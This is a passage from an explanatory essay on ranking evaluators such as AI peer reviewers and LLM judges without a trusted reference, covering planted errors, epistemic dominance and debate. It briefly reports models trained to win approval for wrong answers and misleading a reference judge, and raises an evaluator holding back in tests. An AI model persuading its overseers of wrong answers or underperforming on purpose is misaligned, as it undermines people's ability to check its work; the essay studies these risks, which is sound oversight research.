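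Like Dawid and Skene's method, the result depends on independence. Xu and colleagues assume that two evaluators' responses have nothing in common except the task. An evaluator that always copied or always contradicted a reviewer would share 1 bit of information with that reviewer, the most possible for a yes-or-no verdict on such outputs.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to reviews of scientific papers. A model first rewrites two reviews to remove differences in style. A language model then estimates how probable one review is with and without the other to read, and the increase is the score. A second version also gives the model the paper's abstract, so that a review gets little credit for repeating what the paper is about. Adding the same meaningless sentences to every review significantly raised the scores from a GPT-4o judge, but not those from either version of the method. The method's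 scores also correlated with human ratings about as well as the GPT-4o judge's did. This correlation is useful evidence, but it relies on the human ratings as a reference.

### Later outcomes and planted errors

Later outcomes can also test evaluators, as in the track records that Goldman recommended. But a developer normally learns the outcome only for accepted patches. If a reviewer rejects 40 of 100 patches and nobody uses them, the developer can't learn from outcomes how many of those 40 were good. The developer can therefore use outcomes to measure how often accepted patches fail, but not the reviewer's true positive or true negative rate. When a program crashes, someone also has to decide whether the patch was the cause.

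Planting errors in sound work avoids the wait, because whoever adds an error knows where it is, even if they are no better than the evaluator at finding errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on papers with 100 planted errors. All the reviewers struggled to notice when something was missing. The test did not count false alarms, so a reviewer that objected to everything would have received a perfect score.

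The method assumes that planted errors resemble real ones, and the paper acknowledges that its planted errors may not. The mix of errors can decide the ranking. Suppose one evaluator catches 90% of wrong calculations and 20% of omissions, while another catches 60% of both. If half the planted errors are omissions and the rest are wrong calculations, the second evaluator ranks higher, with 60% to the first's 55%. But if only a fifth of real errors are omissions, the first would catch 76% of real errors and the second still 60%.

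### Reasons that the weaker evaluator accepts

Under one proposal, evaluator A is stronger than evaluator B if B accepts A's reasons after seeing them, but A does not accept B's. Suppose a maintainer rejects a patch that an outside developer accepts. The maintainer shows the developer that the patch removes a setting some users need, and he changes his verdict. He explains why he liked the patch, but she had already considered that and keeps her verdict. Both now think her verdict was better, and they did not need a reference evaluator to reach that conclusion.

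This can rank evaluators differently than credentials do. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that the benchmark's first public example problem made no sense as stated. The mathematician who wrote the problem agreed that it contained a nonsensical formula, thanked the critic, who was from outside the project, and said that it had since been fixed.

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor gave a general account of such arguments in *Sources of the Self* (1989), where he called them reasoning in transitions. He was mainly concerned with moral disagreements, in which people may share no standard for settling who is right. Taylor argued that they can still establish that one view is better than another by showing that moving to it from the other is a gain. The move might resolve a contradiction, clear up a confusion or take account of something the earlier view left out.

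For example, a maintainer who spends an hour reviewing a patch can say what she missed in the first five minutes, such as a file she hadn't opened. Nothing she saw in those five minutes could explain why the longer review was mistaken. She can therefore know that her final verdict is an improvement without knowing that it is correct. This ranks the two reviews only relative to each other, and a third evaluator might later improve on the longer review.

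Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed a related idea called epistemic dominance in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). He wanted to describe an overseer that knows everything relevant that the system it oversees knows. Roughly, evaluator A dominates evaluator B, from the point of view of a third person, if learning B's view would not change that person's mind once they knew A's. If X is whatever the person wants to know, then

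E(X | A's view and B's view) = E(X | A's view)

Evaluator A dominates evaluator B if B's view no longer matters once A's is known, and greater accuracy is not enough for this. Suppose half of all outputs are good, A is right 95% of the time, B is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. An output that A accepts is 95% likely to be good, but this falls to 77% if B rejects it, so B's view still matters. If A can show exactly what B overlooked, however, B's rejection no longer gives anyone a reason for doubt. Exchanging reasons can therefore establish dominance when comparing verdicts can't. Some trust is still needed, because a third person comparing the evaluators has to rely on their own judgment of what each view is worth.

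### When persuasion looks like correction

The main objection is that people also accept bad reasons. A more persuasive evaluator would rank above a better judge, and the better judge would agree with the ranking. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that LLM judges' outputs often seem coherent and plausible when they are wrong. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training made models much better at winning approval for wrong answers, and the trained outputs in Liu and colleagues' work misled even the reference judge.

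An evaluator's acceptance of a reason is evidence that the reason is good only if the evaluator is less likely to accept bad reasons than good ones. Suppose good and bad reasons are equally common, and a weaker evaluator accepts 90% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones. Its acceptance raises the probability that a reason is good from 50% to just 56%. If it accepted only 5% of the bad ones, the probability would rise to 95%.

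One reply is to count only reasons that the weaker evaluator can check for itself. A developer can run a patch on the input that is supposed to crash it, and anyone who knows what a cosine is can see that −√2 must be the wrong value for one. In both cases, eloquence makes little difference. This is the most convincing reply, but it covers only part of what makes an evaluator strong. An experienced counsellor may be unable to give a beginner any checkable proof that advice came too early. If the beginner does not accept the explanation, this test cannot rank the two, even if the counsellor is right.

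Another reply is to let someone argue the other side before the weaker evaluator decides. The debate experiments give this some support, which was strongest when the debaters had information the judge lacked.

A reply closer to Taylor's account is to ask whether the change of mind would survive an explanation of what caused it. A reviewer who changed his verdict because he had missed a bug will not change it back on learning that the maintainer was trying to persuade him, since the bug is still there. A reviewer who was swayed by flattery or a confident tone probably would. This test works only if someone can find out what persuaded the reviewer, and people are often wrong about that.

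Researchers can also measure how easily an evaluator is persuaded to accept bad outputs. They could plant errors in some outputs, have the supposedly stronger evaluator argue that these outputs are good, and count how often the weaker one agrees. If it rarely agrees, its acceptance of other arguments would be better evidence that they are sound. The planted errors would again have to resemble real ones. The stronger evaluator would also have to argue as persuasively in the test as it does elsewhere, because holding back would make the weaker one seem harder to fool than it is.
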